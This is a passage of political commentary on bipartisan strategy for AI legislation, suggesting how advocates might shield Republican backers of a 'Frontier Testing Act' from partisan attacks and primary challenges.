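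Democrats may not want these Republicans to succeed. Karthik Ganapathy, a co-founder of Tomorrow Together, said of Republicans on AI, "I'd rather be us than them," and the group is spending $1.1 million on research into how to talk to voters about the issue. A Republican who helped pass the Frontier Testing Act would weaken the contrast between the parties before the 2028 elections. Brandt could help by asking her party's campaigners not to attack Tennant on AI, much as both parties agreed in 1991 not to use Soviet aid against each other.

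The easiest way to protect a champion may be timing. Hawley and Ted Cruz won't face another primary until after Trump's term ends, but House Republicans such as Jay Obernolte will face theirs while Trump is still president and can endorse a rival. An advocate could reasonably ask senators like Hawley and Cruz to lead publicly, and ask House members for less visible help, such as amendments in committee, until their primaries are over.
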